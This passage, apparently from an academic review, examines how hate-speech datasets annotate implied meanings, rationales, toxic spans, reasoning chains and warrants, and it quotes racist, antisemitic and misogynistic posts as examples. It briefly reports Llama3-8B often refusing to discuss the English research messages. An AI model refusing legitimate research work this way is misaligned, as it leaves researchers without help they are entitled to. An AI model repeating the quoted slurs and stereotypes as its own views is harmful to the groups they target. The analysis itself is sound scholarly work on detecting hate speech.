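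| Step | What the reader has to supply | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Dark humour" is humour about grim subjects. | Interpretive |
| 2 | Humour cannot pick cotton, so the joke is treating it as a person. | Interpretive |
| 3 | "Dark" can also describe skin, so the person is Black. | Interpretive |
| 4 | Slaveholders in the United States forced Black people to pick cotton. | Interpretive |
| 5 | The joke presents slave labour as typical of Black people in general. | Interpretive |
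| **Recorded** | **"black folks are slaves"** | **Implied statement** |
| 6 | Presenting Black people as slaves demeans them, and using slavery as a punchline makes light of it. | Evaluative |
| 7 | A post that does this could offend someone, which is all the definition requires. | Evaluative |
| **Recorded** | **"offensive"** | **Label** |

Yang and colleagues mention only steps 3 and 4, the double meaning of "dark" and the history behind "picks cotton". The other steps are a reconstruction, and someone else might divide them differently. But any reconstruction needs more than those two premises, because neither supports a generalisation from one imagined cotton picker to all Black people.

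That generalisation, step 5, is also the least secure. Taken literally, "black folks are slaves" is false, and the writer presumably doesn't believe it. A weaker version, that many people associate Black Americans with slavery, is true, and a history teacher could say it without offending anyone. The annotator probably meant that the joke reduces Black people to slaves. This describes what the writer does with the association, and the sentence pattern has no obvious place for it.

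### Interpreting a message and judging it

The implied statement comes between the interpretive and the evaluative steps, so the gap has a part on each side of it.

To interpret the cotton joke, a reader needs vocabulary and history, and a person who doesn't know that enslaved people picked cotton can look it up. Readers who know the same history can still disagree about whether a joke about slavery demeans Black people or mocks the slaveholders, because the answer depends on how they think a joke affects the people in it and on how the researchers worded their definition.

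Whether the post about Korean names counts as hate speech depends on the definition. Sap and colleagues' workers had to decide only whether it could offend anyone. ElSherief and colleagues define implicit hate as language that disparages a protected group or person, or conveys prejudicial and harmful views about them. Two people could agree that the post implies Korean people have weird names, and that it is offensive under Sap and colleagues' question, but disagree about whether it is hate speech.

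Researchers can easily blur this difference when they reuse a dataset. Yang and colleagues, for example, treated the "offensive" label in the Social Bias Inference Corpus as a "hate" label in their experiments, although nobody had judged those posts under a definition of hate speech. If the dataset recorded the evaluative step, later users could check which posts would still qualify as hate speech.

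Sometimes the recorded statement sounds like praise. In one post in the same corpus, a Black student throws a paper ball at a bin and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. One of the implied statements recorded for the post is that Black people "are good at basketball". To see why this is offensive, a reader needs the further premise that it is demeaning to expect athletic skill from someone because of race. Another recorded statement, "black men are defined by athletic skill", is also a plausible interpretation, and it explains far more of the label because it comes much closer to including that premise.

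### A true statement with an offensive label

The evaluative part of the gap is widest in a joke about Anne Frank, which Yang and colleagues also take from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The joke quotes her as saying that she thinks a lot but doesn't say much, then adds that she has lately proved this by saying nothing for almost a century. Its label is "offensive", and the recorded statements are "jewish people were rounded up and killed in the holocaust" and "jewish people were victims of a genocide".

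Both statements are true and could appear in a school textbook. Neither is a stereotype or gives a reason to call the joke offensive. They would describe what a museum's tribute to Anne Frank refers to just as well.

The missing reasoning is not hard to write down. Anne Frank was a Jewish girl who died in a Nazi concentration camp, so her long silence means that she is dead. The joke turns her death into a punchline by presenting her silence as a personality trait. These steps interpret the joke, while the evaluative premise is that making fun of her death is disrespectful to her and to others whom the Nazis persecuted. Someone who rejects this premise, perhaps because they think jokes about atrocities are acceptable, could agree with every recorded statement and still reject the label.

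The annotators roughly followed the form's instructions. They had to state something the post "referenced or implied" about the group, and this joke refers to the Holocaust. The form had no separate question about why the reference was offensive.

Annotators could still volunteer the reason, and at least one did, writing "trivializes harm to victims" about a joke on child trafficking. This phrase doesn't follow the requested pattern or attribute anything to a group, but it explains the label better than the two sentences about the Holocaust explain theirs. Annotators would presumably have given more answers like it if they had been asked what makes the post offensive.

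### How a call to action becomes a belief

An implied statement in the Implicit Hate Corpus can leave out the message's main point. For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", the published human annotation gives "white people" as the target and "white people are superior to other races" as the implied statement.

The tweet calls for revolution, though its writer may well believe in white superiority too. "The only solution" also presupposes a problem, which the reader has to infer is the presence or the rights of people who are not white. The annotated statement contains neither the problem nor the proposed remedy. Since someone could believe that white people are superior without wanting a revolution, a reader who saw only the statement could not tell that the tweet proposed one.

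This also affects the evaluative step. Under a definition that covers incitement, the call to revolution is the obvious reason for the label, but the statement leaves it out.

The sentence pattern seems to be part of the problem. It was designed to attach a trait or habit to a group, as in "immigrants take jobs", and doesn't suit demands about what should happen. Schouten and colleagues handle such messages by separating the content of a message from the writer's attitude to it, so they can record a revolution as something the writer wants rather than something the writer believes to be true.

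The instructions probably contributed as well. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in conversations, distinguishes harmful assertions made plainly but without toxic words from messages that state one thing and imply another. According to *ToxiREX*, free-text implied statements are mainly a way to handle the second kind. The revolution tweet is closer to the first, but its annotators had to write what it was "actually implying" without copying from it. Anyone who followed those instructions closely would look for something beyond the open call.

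The same thing happened with a tweet whose writer wishes that a man with a gun had been there and tells white people that "they hate us". The published statement, "non-whites hate whites", keeps the grievance but omits the wish for an armed man.

The corpus does keep some of this information in its category labels. The tweet about the gunman is labeled "threatening", and the revolution tweet is labeled "incitement". But ElSherief and colleagues define incitement as flaunting the unity and power of one's own group or elevating hate groups and their ideologies, so that label does not establish that the tweet calls for anything. The two categories make up 1,935 of the 6,346 messages, about 30%. Not all of those contain a demand or a threat that the pattern would omit, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

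Annotators could adapt the pattern. One worker on the Social Bias Inference Corpus wrote "black people should be slaves" for a joke that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The word "should" makes the sentence express a wish instead of a trait. An annotator could also have written that white people should revolt, so the loss was avoidable even in a short sentence.

### Marking the words responsible

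Other researchers have annotators mark the parts of a message that justify its label instead of writing a new sentence. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) did this for *HateXplain*, whose posts come from Twitter and Gab. If a majority of a post's three annotators had called it hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. The original annotators did this where possible, but some highlights came from people justifying a judgement they had not made. Posts that the majority considered normal have no highlights.

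Each person's highlights become a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every marked word. Mathew and colleagues average these rows and convert the averages into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = exp(aᵢ / τ) / sum over all words j of exp(aⱼ / τ)

Here aᵢ is the share of annotators who marked the word, and τ (the "temperature") controls how strongly the weight concentrates on marked words. Suppose all three annotators mark the last word of a five-word post, two mark the word before it, and nobody marks the rest. The last word gets about 35% of the weight when τ = 1 and about 83% when τ = 0.2. A model can then learn to focus its attention on the same words as the annotators.

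The weights record which words annotators marked and how many annotators marked each one, but not what they took the words to mean. If one annotator marks "dark" in the cotton joke because of its double meaning and another marks it because they find dark jokes tasteless, the resulting data are identical.

*HateXplain* is also a poor guide to how well this method works on implicit hate. Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching for words on lists from earlier research, and deciding what to mark is easy when a post contains a slur. Annotators marked an average of about 5.5 words per hateful post, while posts in the whole dataset average about 23 words. The three content words they highlighted most often in hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems", which occur in 30% of those posts. For offensive posts, the top three were two insults and "white", which occur in 47% of the posts.

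Annotators of *HateXplain* agreed only moderately. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for the words they marked and 0.42 for the labels. In a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, agreement was higher on the labels (0.75) than on the marked words (0.62). The *HateXplain* figures don't show that people agree more about reasons than about labels, because the labels apply to whole posts and the marks to words within them, and annotators marked words only in posts that the majority had already labelled hateful or offensive.

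Researchers are still collecting highlights of this kind. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets in Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese, and mixtures of English with Tamil and Kannada. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level highlights in Hindi, Telugu and English, and describes *HateXplain* as still one of the few sources of human rationales for English hate speech.

### Messages with nothing to mark

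Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) organised *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, a competition in which systems had to find a post's "toxic spans", the stretches of text responsible for its toxic label. Crowdworkers had marked these spans in posts already labelled toxic, taken from an existing collection of news comments. The dataset stores the position of every marked character. For "You're just silly.", the answer is characters 12 to 16 ("silly").

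*MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), an entry in the competition, describes the task as finding toxic spans only "when detecting such spans is possible". Apparently it was not always possible, since 485 of the 7,939 training posts (6%) have no marked span, according to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), another entry. Yet one of these posts explicitly insults some people, calling them "silver spoon parasites".

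An empty answer is difficult to interpret because the dataset stores the same empty list whatever the reason for it. Schouten and colleagues take it to mean that the whole message is toxic, but it could also mean that the annotators could not agree on any words, or that they did not find the message toxic.

Schouten and colleagues accept that spans work well for explicit insults and can save moderators time. But they object that a span marks words as somehow responsible without specifying how, which they consider "too vague to be useful" for implicit or context-dependent messages. They test the idea by removing or replacing words. In a comment that calls someone "a paid liberal hack of stupidity", the annotators marked only "stupidity". Without that word, the comment still calls someone a paid hack, so the word can't be solely responsible. Another comment, "Fits the despicable piece of trash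 like a glove", has no marked span. Replacing "the despicable piece of trash" with "him" makes the comment seem harmless, which suggests that the annotators should have marked the phrase.

Open demands are difficult to annotate with spans for a different reason. The message that Jews should be evicted from white countries is hateful because of its whole assertion, so the only reasonable span is the whole sentence, and marking it adds no information beyond the label. The same would apply to "white revolution is the only solution".

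Toxic spans are harder still to mark in conversations. Schouten and colleagues describe a violent message followed by the reply that a brick is more effective, and ask whether the two belong to one toxic span. Then they change the first message to a friendly joke about a pie in the face. The reply still depends on the first message for its meaning, but all the hostility now comes from the reply. Annotators could mark the same words in the reply in both conversations, even though the reply contributes something different in each.

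This objection is strongest against spans used alone. In the cotton joke, an annotator would probably mark "dark" and "picks cotton", where the reader has to supply a second meaning or a piece of history. The implied statement "black folks are slaves" doesn't identify those places. A dataset with both would show where the interpretation starts and ends, though a reader would still have to work out the connection between skin colour, cotton and slavery. Schouten and colleagues propose making spans more informative by tying each one to a particular question, such as who the message is about or what it expresses about them.

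## Reasoning chains and unstated premises

An implied statement records where an interpretation ends, and highlighted words suggest where it starts. Two research teams have asked people to write down the reasoning in between. In *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022) collected chains of sentences that lead from an innocent-looking remark to an open insult. In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) looked for a single missing premise, which they call the warrant.

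### From a book club to an insult

Zhang and colleagues begin with an elderly neighbour who tells a girl that her piano playing has really improved. The remark may be a complaint phrased as a compliment. The neighbour can know she has improved only by hearing her play, so the playing may be too loud. The paper's dataset, SLIGHT, contains remarks of this kind with the reasoning steps written out.

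Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk invented all of the examples. Each worker received three personal attributes of an imagined listener, such as "I wear contacts", and chose one. The worker then wrote three replies to it: an implicitly offensive one, an explicitly offensive one with the same meaning, and an inoffensive one. Finally, the worker wrote a chain of reasoning from the implicitly offensive reply to the explicitly offensive one.

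In the main example, the listener loves book clubs and goes to one every week. Someone replies, "Some places with free food, right?" The reasoning chain goes from this reply to "You are fat" in five steps.

| Step | Sentence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You love book clubs with free food. | Attribute insertion |
| 2 | You go to book clubs for free food. | Rephrasing |
| 3 | You love free food and eating. | Rephrasing |
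| 4 | You love eating a lot, which makes you fat. | Knowledge insertion |
| 5 | You are fat. | Rephrasing |

**Attribute insertion** adds the listener's attribute to the first step, so that a program reading only that sentence has the context. **Knowledge insertion** adds a general belief, in this case that eating a lot makes people fat. **Rephrasing** should restate the previous step more simply or more openly without changing its meaning.

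The types come from a second round, in which three workers per example edited the steps into a standard format. Zhang and colleagues dropped every example with a step that fitted none of the three types, which left 1,050 of the original 2,657. The remaining chains have three to six steps, 4.84 on average. Rephrasing accounts for 59.6% of the steps, knowledge insertion for 21.5% and attribute insertion for 18.9%, so a typical chain has about one knowledge step and three rephrasing steps.

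Some of the rephrasing steps involve substantial inference. In a chain about pancakes, "You got extra energy from eating" leads to "You eat too much", which adds a judgement about quantity. In the book-club chain, step 2 is probably the biggest leap, since a person can love a club that serves food without going there for the food. These chains have reasoning gaps of their own, which the label "rephrasing" makes harder to notice.

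The recorded knowledge sometimes supports the reverse of the inference it is meant to justify. One chain goes from "You should lose weight" to "You are fat", with "Fat people should lose weight" as the recorded knowledge. That rule doesn't establish that everyone who should lose weight is fat, and a boxer before a weigh-in might be a counterexample. The reader instead guesses the most likely explanation for the remark. Philosophers call this abduction, and it suits conversational implicature, where listeners ask why a speaker chose to mention something. But it means that the premises in a chain often don't entail the conclusion.

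Zhang and colleagues sort the inserted knowledge into facts about words ("classic things are old"), common sense ("salad is healthy") and "folk knowledge", such as the belief that smart people don't make mistakes, which may be mere opinion and may be false. They think such beliefs are worth collecting because a program needs them to model how a particular person interprets a remark. A stereotype in a hateful message would usually count as folk knowledge too, since a reader has to know it to understand the message but does not have to believe it.

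All five steps in the book-club chain are interpretive. The chain stops at "You are fat," so SLIGHT leaves out the evaluative step, the unstated premise that saying this to someone is offensive.

### What the classifiers missed

Zhang and colleagues tested five existing classifiers on the remarks. The classifiers were built on BERT and two similar language models and trained on collections of offensive posts and comments. On average, they recognised 89.8% of the explicit insults but only 10.7% of the implicit ones, with individual classifiers ranging from 1.7% to 15.9% on the implicit remarks. They correctly identified 97.4% of the inoffensive remarks.

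The classifiers probably failed partly because they lacked context. They seem to have received each remark without the listener's attribute, and a question about free food is harmless without the mention of a book club. Many people would presumably fail the same test, but there is no human score for comparison.

The classifiers' accuracy rose along the chain. They labelled 8% to 24% of the sentences offensive just before the knowledge step and 30% to 51% just after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge matters a great deal. However, the insulting word often first appears at the knowledge step. In the book-club chain, "fat" enters at step 4, so the classifiers may have responded only to the word.

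### Scoring a chain

Could a program follow the steps if it had them? To find out, Zhang and colleagues used entailment models, which read two sentences and estimate how likely it is that the first entails the second. They multiplied the estimates for all the steps in a chain:

E(chain) = E(s₀ → s₁) × E(s₁ → s₂) × … × E(s₍L−1₎ → s₍L₎)

Here s₀ is the implicit remark, s₍L₎ is the explicit insult and L is the number of steps. If each of five steps scores 0.8, the chain scores about 0.33. Multiplying the step scores treats the steps as independent and penalises long chains, as Zhang's team acknowledges. For comparison, the team also scored the direct step from s₀ to s₍L₎.

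They then repeated the test with the belief from the knowledge step attached to every earlier sentence, so that step 3 would become "You love free food and eating, and eating a lot makes people fat." The table gives the average scores for all chains from two entailment models, multiplied by 100.

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jump | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Through the chain | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Direct jump, with knowledge | 15.0 | 10.9 |
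| Through the chain, with knowledge | 23.5 | 14.1 |

With RoBERTa, the added knowledge roughly doubles the chain score, from 11.5 to 23.5. It also doubles the score for the direct jump, to 15.0, which means much of the gain would occur without the intermediate steps. The steps do seem to help the model use the knowledge, since the chain score is still well above the direct score.

The published results include an average score for each step, but multiplying these averages doesn't give the average chain score. Suppose one chain's two steps score 0.9 and 0.1, and another's score 0.1 and 0.9. Each step averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25, but each chain scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For RoBERTa's three-step chains, the product of the step averages is 17.7, while the average chain score is 14.3.

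The overall averages are also hard to reconcile with the scores for each length. Without added knowledge, RoBERTa's chain scores are 14.3 for three steps, 13.1 for four, 4.6 for five and 5.4 for six. Sixty chains have three steps and 39 have six, so an average length of 4.84 implies that about 860 of the 1,050 chains have five. The average score over all chains would then be about 5.9, not the reported 11.5. The same calculation gives 5.6 for the direct jump, so the chain would have almost no advantage. With added knowledge, it gives about 20 for the chain and 13 for the direct jump. If these estimates are right, the steps help RoBERTa only when it is also given the relevant knowledge.

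To estimate how well a complete system might perform, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the chain score by each classifier's accuracy on explicit insults. For RoBERTa with knowledge, the estimates range from 18.6% to 22.7%, higher than any classifier's accuracy when applied directly to the implicit remarks. Without the knowledge, the estimates for three of the five classifiers are lower than their direct accuracy.

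These percentages do not measure how many remarks were classified correctly. The program was also given the whole chain, written by a person, including the insult at the end. A working detector would have to find the chain itself. It would also have to avoid finding one behind an innocent remark such as "I love pancakes, too", which a determined writer could probably connect to the same insult about weight. The experiment did not test this, because it scored no chains for the inoffensive replies.

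SLIGHT is also a limited guide to hate speech because the researchers removed attributes related to ethnicity, gender and other protected classes, partly to reduce the risk of harm. The sample chains end in insults about weight, age, education or skill, which most definitions of hate speech do not cover. People who are paid to invent indirect insults may also use neater reasoning than people who mean them. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) found in *SoftHateBench* that detectors did worse when hostility depended on inference and improved when they received the intermediate steps, which is some evidence that the general pattern extends to hateful content.

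### Toulmin's warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published his model of everyday argument in 1958. In the model's simplest form, a person supports a **claim** with a **reason** (also called grounds or data). The **warrant** is the premise that makes the reason relevant to the claim, and people usually leave it unstated.

*GroundWork* (2026) gives the example of a debate about protected bike lanes, where the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces cyclists' risk of crashes. Someone could accept all the evidence about the lanes and still dispute that warrant. The full model also includes backing, which supports the warrant; a qualifier, which limits how strongly the claim holds; and a rebuttal, which names circumstances in which the claim would fail.

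Muti and colleagues apply the model to the post about lowering standards to hire more women. They give its claim as "hiring more women would lower our standards" and its warrant as "women are less qualified than men". They don't state the reason, but it must be something like "somebody proposes to hire more women". The warrant explains why that proposal would threaten standards. Muti and colleagues argue that a generalisation about women, such as that women don't understand sport, separates misogyny from an attack on one person.

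This warrant is almost identical to the implied statement that Sap and colleagues expected from the same post. Muti and colleagues treat the implied statements in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus as warrants. Toulmin's model adds the statement's role in an argument, which a dataset captures only if it also stores the claim and the reason.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that freely written warrants can still rest on further unstated assumptions. An enthymeme is an argument with a part left unsaid, and the paper requires that the stated and recovered premises together entail the conclusion. The warrant about women's qualifications does not meet this requirement. Even if women were less qualified on average, an employer could hire more of them without lowering any standard, as long as enough women met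 the standard. The argument also needs the premise that too few women meet it.

An annotator could always make the argument valid by adding the premise "if we hire more women, our standards will fall", but that would explain nothing. To prevent this, the paper requires annotators to identify a recognised pattern of argument, such as arguing from authority or from cause to effect, that justifies the premise they add.

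### Italian comments and their assumptions

Muti and colleagues built a dataset called ImplicIT-Mis from 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, the shortest of which is a single word. The comments date from November 2023 to January 2024 and reply to news stories about women or to posts on community pages known for tolerating misogyny. About 70% come from the pages of two newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *Il Messaggero*. One of the researchers, who has been a target of misogyny, selected the comments by hand and judged all of them misogynistic.

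Three master's students wrote the implied meanings of 150 of the comments, 50 each. The researchers told them that an expert had already judged the comments sexist or misogynistic, and asked them to complete the sentence "This comment is sexist because it implies that ...". One example was "Bau bau" (woof woof), which implies that the woman in question is a dog, an insult in Italian as in English. The students did not have to write a claim or a reason. Toulmin's terms appear only in the prompts that the researchers later gave to language models, so the human-written part of the dataset contains implied statements much like those in the earlier corpora.

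A fourth person, with a master's-level background in gender studies and criminology, wrote their own versions for 75 of the comments. Muti and colleagues compared each pair with two automatic measures. BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, was 0.437. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words so that synonyms can match, was 0.685. Muti and colleagues conclude that the writers used different words but tended to reach the same interpretation.

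That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Three of the four examples in the instructions describe what is implied about "the woman in question", and if the writers copied this opening, their sentences would overlap regardless of what came next. BERTScore also poorly separated good interpretations from bad ones later in the same study. Mistral-7B, one of the language models, scored 0.823 against the human statements in English, although a manual check found only about half of its statements valid. A better test would have a third person judge whether the two sentences in each pair make the same accusation.

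### Valid warrants and right labels

In 2024, Muti and colleagues tested two small language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The English data consisted of 2,409 messages about women from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus. Some prompts asked the models to label a message immediately, while others asked them to write its implied assumption first, or its claim and warrant first. Every message counted as misogynistic, so the models could be scored only on recall, the share of messages they recognised as misogynistic. These are the results for prompts that included a few worked examples.

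| | Llama3-8B, Italian | Llama3-8B, English | Mistral-7B, Italian | Mistral-7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| Assumption first | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.461 | 0.685 |
| Claim and warrant first | 0.725 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Writing out the reasoning helped Mistral-7B but hurt Llama3-8B. Recall doesn't show whether Mistral-7B understood the messages better or just became more likely to answer yes. Llama3-8B often refused to discuss the English messages, and the researchers counted refusals as "not misogynistic". Counting refusals as correct would have raised its English recall from 0.616 to 0.914 when the assumption came first.

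They also read 150 outputs in each language. Llama3-8B wrote valid warrants for 35% of the Italian comments, and Mistral-7B wrote valid assumptions for about half of the English messages. The most common problem was a plainly wrong inference. In 17 of the Italian cases, the model failed to identify who or what a comment referred to. One comment compares a singer unfavourably with "Pozzi", who "didn't sing" but did the same job. This refers to Moana Pozzi, a porn actress, but Llama3-8B wrote that Pozzi was the better singer.

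The researchers' judgement of what is valid is open to question in places. For a message that good girls don't get raped, a model wrote that women have control over whether they are raped. Muti and colleagues count this as an error, in a category for outputs that misread a message and end up supporting it. But the output seems about right as a description of what the message's writer assumes. The sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether the model was stating that assumption or agreeing with it.

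The model often labelled a message correctly but explained it wrongly. Muti and colleagues report that this happened with 37% of the correctly labelled English messages and all of the correctly labelled Italian ones. The Italian figure conflicts with their own list of errors, which has only three comments with a valid warrant and a wrong label. If 35% of the warrants for the 150 Italian comments were valid, about 50 comments must have had both a valid warrant and the right label. Even so, if the model's overall recall of 0.725 held for these comments, it labelled about 109 correctly, and more than half of those had no valid warrant.

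In other cases, the model's reasoning led it away from a correct answer. Llama3-8B labelled a comment calling a woman an "anorexic liar" as misogynistic when prompted only for a label. When prompted to reason first, it generated the claim that anorexia affects both men and women and changed its answer. The claim is true but irrelevant, and the feminine ending of the Italian word for "anorexic" shows that the comment is about a woman.

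In *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of 13 social patterns, such as victim blaming or double standards, a message drew on. GPT-4o-mini did best, but its F1 score, averaged over the patterns, was only 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian. Random guessing scored under 0.08. The human annotators also found the task hard. Their agreement on a trial batch, measured by average kappa, was 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian, so nobody should expect a model to score close to 1.

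*RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) again used ImplicIT-Mis, with a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Given each comment and the headline it replied to, the model recognised 89.1% of the comments as misogynistic. Two of the researchers then scored its explanations for 100 comments from 0 (unsupported or invented) to 2 (identifies the misogynistic assumption and has clear support). The average score was 0.59, compared with 1.35 for 100 English messages, many of them jokes that required less background knowledge.

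Crescenzi and colleagues tried to improve the model's explanations by supplying relevant passages from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, or two books about misogyny and anti-feminism. The books helped most, raising recall on the Italian comments to 92.3% and the average explanation score to 0.93. Wikipedia helped when a comment referred to a particular person. For example, one commenter attacked Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken out after her sister's murder, by writing that dignity lies in silence. Without any added passages, the model's explanation was that women are exploited to attract attention. Adding the Wikipedia article produced an explanation much closer to the comment's meaning, that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified.

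These results show why a correct label is poor evidence that a model has found the right warrant, so a test of any newer model would need to check the label and the warrant separately. They don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do, because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of a 2024 model and the others are small.

### Premises and conclusions in hateful posts

Annotators can also mark the parts of the argument in the message itself. In 2023, Furman and colleagues published ASOHMO, a collection of hateful tweets with each tweet's justification and conclusion marked. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, describe it as the first work of this kind. They chose not to use it because a justification or conclusion in a tweet can be just a hashtag.

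They turned instead to Stormfront, a white supremacist forum with longer messages. A language model extracted the premises, the conclusion and an implied statement from each post, and two people checked and corrected the results. Of the 350 longest hateful posts in an existing dataset, only 200 had at least one premise and a conclusion. Toulmin's model would be of little use for the other 150, or for a comment like "Bau bau". The team added 27 partly rewritten posts, for a total of 227.

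The annotators also judged whether each part was hateful when read alone.

| Hateful when read alone | Share of the 227 posts |
|---|---|
| Premises and conclusion | 43.9% |
| Only the conclusion | 30.2% |
| Only one or more premises | 19.3% |
| Neither | 6.6% |

The last row represents 15 posts. In one, the writer compares Irish prisons to luxury hotels, adds that "they" may never be caught, and concludes that crime pays in Ireland. Bonaldi and colleagues think the hate in such posts most likely lies in the inference between the parts or in the implied statement. If so, even a complete record of what the writer stated would omit the reason for the label.

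Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Leveraging Argument Structure to Predict Content Hatefulness*, give an example where only the conclusion is hateful. From the premises that gay people want marriage and that they don't want it for the paperwork, a writer concludes that they are after the right to adopt "defenseless children". The reader still has to supply the accusation that the children would be in danger.

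Ocampo and Ceolin used WSF-ARG+, an existing extension of the collection that adds 136 non-hateful posts, to test whether the structure of a post's argument could predict its label. A classifier given only the number of premises in each post reached an F1 score of 0.70, probably because the non-hateful posts had more premises (2.7 on average, against 1.8 for the hateful ones). When the classifier was also given which parts were hateful, the score rose to 0.957.

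That second result is less impressive than it looks, because the high score mostly reflects what the annotators had already decided. Annotators had marked hateful parts only in the hateful posts, and the experiment treated all parts of the other posts as non-hateful. A rule that labels a post hateful if any part of it is hateful would make only 15 mistakes in 363 posts and score exactly 0.957. Those mistakes would be the posts in which neither the premises nor the conclusion is hateful alone, which are the posts where the missing inference matters.

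### A record of thought or a later justification

Each of Zhang and colleagues' chains is at best one person's idea of how a listener might get from a remark to an insult. Zhang and colleagues describe the chains as accounts of the mental process by which a person can reach an offensive interpretation, but the way workers wrote them gives little reason to think that anyone followed those steps. Each worker invented both the remark and the insult, and so knew the insult before writing the steps that led to it. Other people then edited the steps and removed chains that didn't fit the format.

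The Italian students, like the annotators who wrote implied statements for the Implicit Hate Corpus, worked from judgements that someone else had already made. The students' reasons may be excellent, but they cannot show how the expert reached the original judgement or whether the students would have reached it on their own.

The best way to record reasoning depends on how the record will be used. A moderator who has to defend a decision needs a justification that others can examine, even if the first reader didn't reason that way. A warrant works well for this, because a critic can dispute a specific sentence. A researcher who wants to know why readers disagree, or whether a model reasons as people do, needs evidence of what readers thought. Chains written to justify a verdict already reached are poor evidence of that. Better evidence would come from asking all readers, including those who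 find the message harmless, first what it means and then whether it is hateful.

Even as a justification, a single chain can wrongly suggest that there is only one route from the message to its hateful meaning. Zhang and colleagues mention three insults that a listener could find in the remark about free food. All three could share the first two steps of the chain, but each then needs different knowledge. The first belief in the table comes from SLIGHT, and the other two are reconstructions.

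| Insult | Belief that leads to it |
|---|---|
| You are fat. | Eating a lot makes people fat. |
| You are poor. | People who look for free food can't afford to buy it. |
| You are not smart or sophisticated. | People who go to a book club for the food don't care about books. |

A listener who is sensitive about money might hear only "You are poor." SLIGHT stores one insult and one reasoning chain for each remark, and the experiments treat that chain as the correct one, so a program that reasoned its way to "You are poor" would get no credit. Muti and colleagues kept both versions for the 75 comments that two people had interpreted, which gives 225 statements for 150 comments. The other 75 comments have only one version, so they can't show whether another reader would have found a different assumption.

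## Splitting an implication into fixed questions

When two annotators describe an implication in their own words, somebody has to judge whether they have described the same accusation. Answers to fixed questions are easier to compare. Schouten and colleagues propose a set of such questions called the toxic reasoning schema, where "toxic" covers hateful, abusive and offensive language.

The schema splits an implication into a proposition about a subject and people's attitudes to that proposition. In the message demanding the eviction of Jews from white countries, the proposition is that the eviction happens, and the writer's attitude is desire. Someone warning of the eviction would express the same proposition, but their attitude would be belief.

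### What annotators record

Annotators choose one of three types of content and decide whether it is negative or positive. The implications below paraphrase examples from Schouten and colleagues.

| Content | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation:** something that affects the subject | White people suffer genocide | A man gets the job |
| **Quality:** the subject's nature or abilities | Women are timid | Japanese people are intelligent |
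| **Behaviour:** what the subject does | "You" kill people | White people invented civilisation |

Positive content can still be hateful, because praise for one group may demean another. The remaining traits describe who the proposition is about, when it applies and what people think of it.

| Trait | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Comparison | None, or another person or group |
| Specificity | An individual, an individual attacked as a member of a group, or a whole group |
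| Group type | Gender, religion, nationality and so on |
| Role in the conversation | The writer's side, the other participant's side, or someone outside |
| Time | Past, present or future |
| Source of the inference | Form, standing meaning or utterance meaning |
| Writer's attitudes | Belief, desire, and intent (a commitment to making it true, or responsibility for it) |
| Typical person's attitudes | Belief and desire |
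| Expert's attitude | Belief |

An expert here is anyone qualified to assess whether the proposition is true. Annotators infer all these attitudes from the message and its context, so the answers may differ from what the writer thinks. Schouten and colleagues considered adding the attitude of the group under discussion, but left it out because they knew of no category that depended on it.

### A white grievance, trait by trait

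Schouten and colleagues translated the categories of the Implicit Hate Corpus into the schema to show that it can express existing categories. One of these is white grievance, which ElSherief and colleagues define as expressing frustration over a minority's perceived privilege and portraying majority groups as the real victims of racism. Their example is "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist."

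An annotator first has to turn the post into a proposition, which could reasonably be "white people suffer from racism that treats their lives as worthless." The table's middle column gives the published requirements for white grievance, and the last column is a reconstruction of how this post meets them.

| Part of the definition | What the mapping requires | The post |
|---|---|---|
| A majority group | The subject is the writer's own group or a member of it | White people as a whole |
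| The real victims | The content is harm, a kind of negative situation | Racism against white people |
| The portrayal is sincere | The writer believes the proposition | Yes |
| Frustration | The writer neither wants the harm nor intends it | Neither |
| Only perceived | A typical person neither believes nor wants it, and an expert does not believe it | None of these |

The mapping leaves the other traits open. The post is about the present and compares white people with Black people, but a complaint about the past with no comparison would also qualify.

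The mapping does not require the writer's group to be white or a majority. A Black writer who complains about police violence also describes harm to their own group, believes the description and does not want the harm. The mapping distinguishes that complaint from a white grievance only by the attitudes of the typical person and the expert, so the label depends on a judgement about whether the complaint is justified.

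The coding also depends on which implication the annotator chooses. In writing "Sounds racist", the writer accuses the people who use the slogan, and an annotator could reasonably record this as negative behaviour by people outside the conversation. The post would then no longer fit white grievance but could count as misinformation, which in the mapping covers any claim about a target that the writer believes and an expert would reject.

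### How a threat differs

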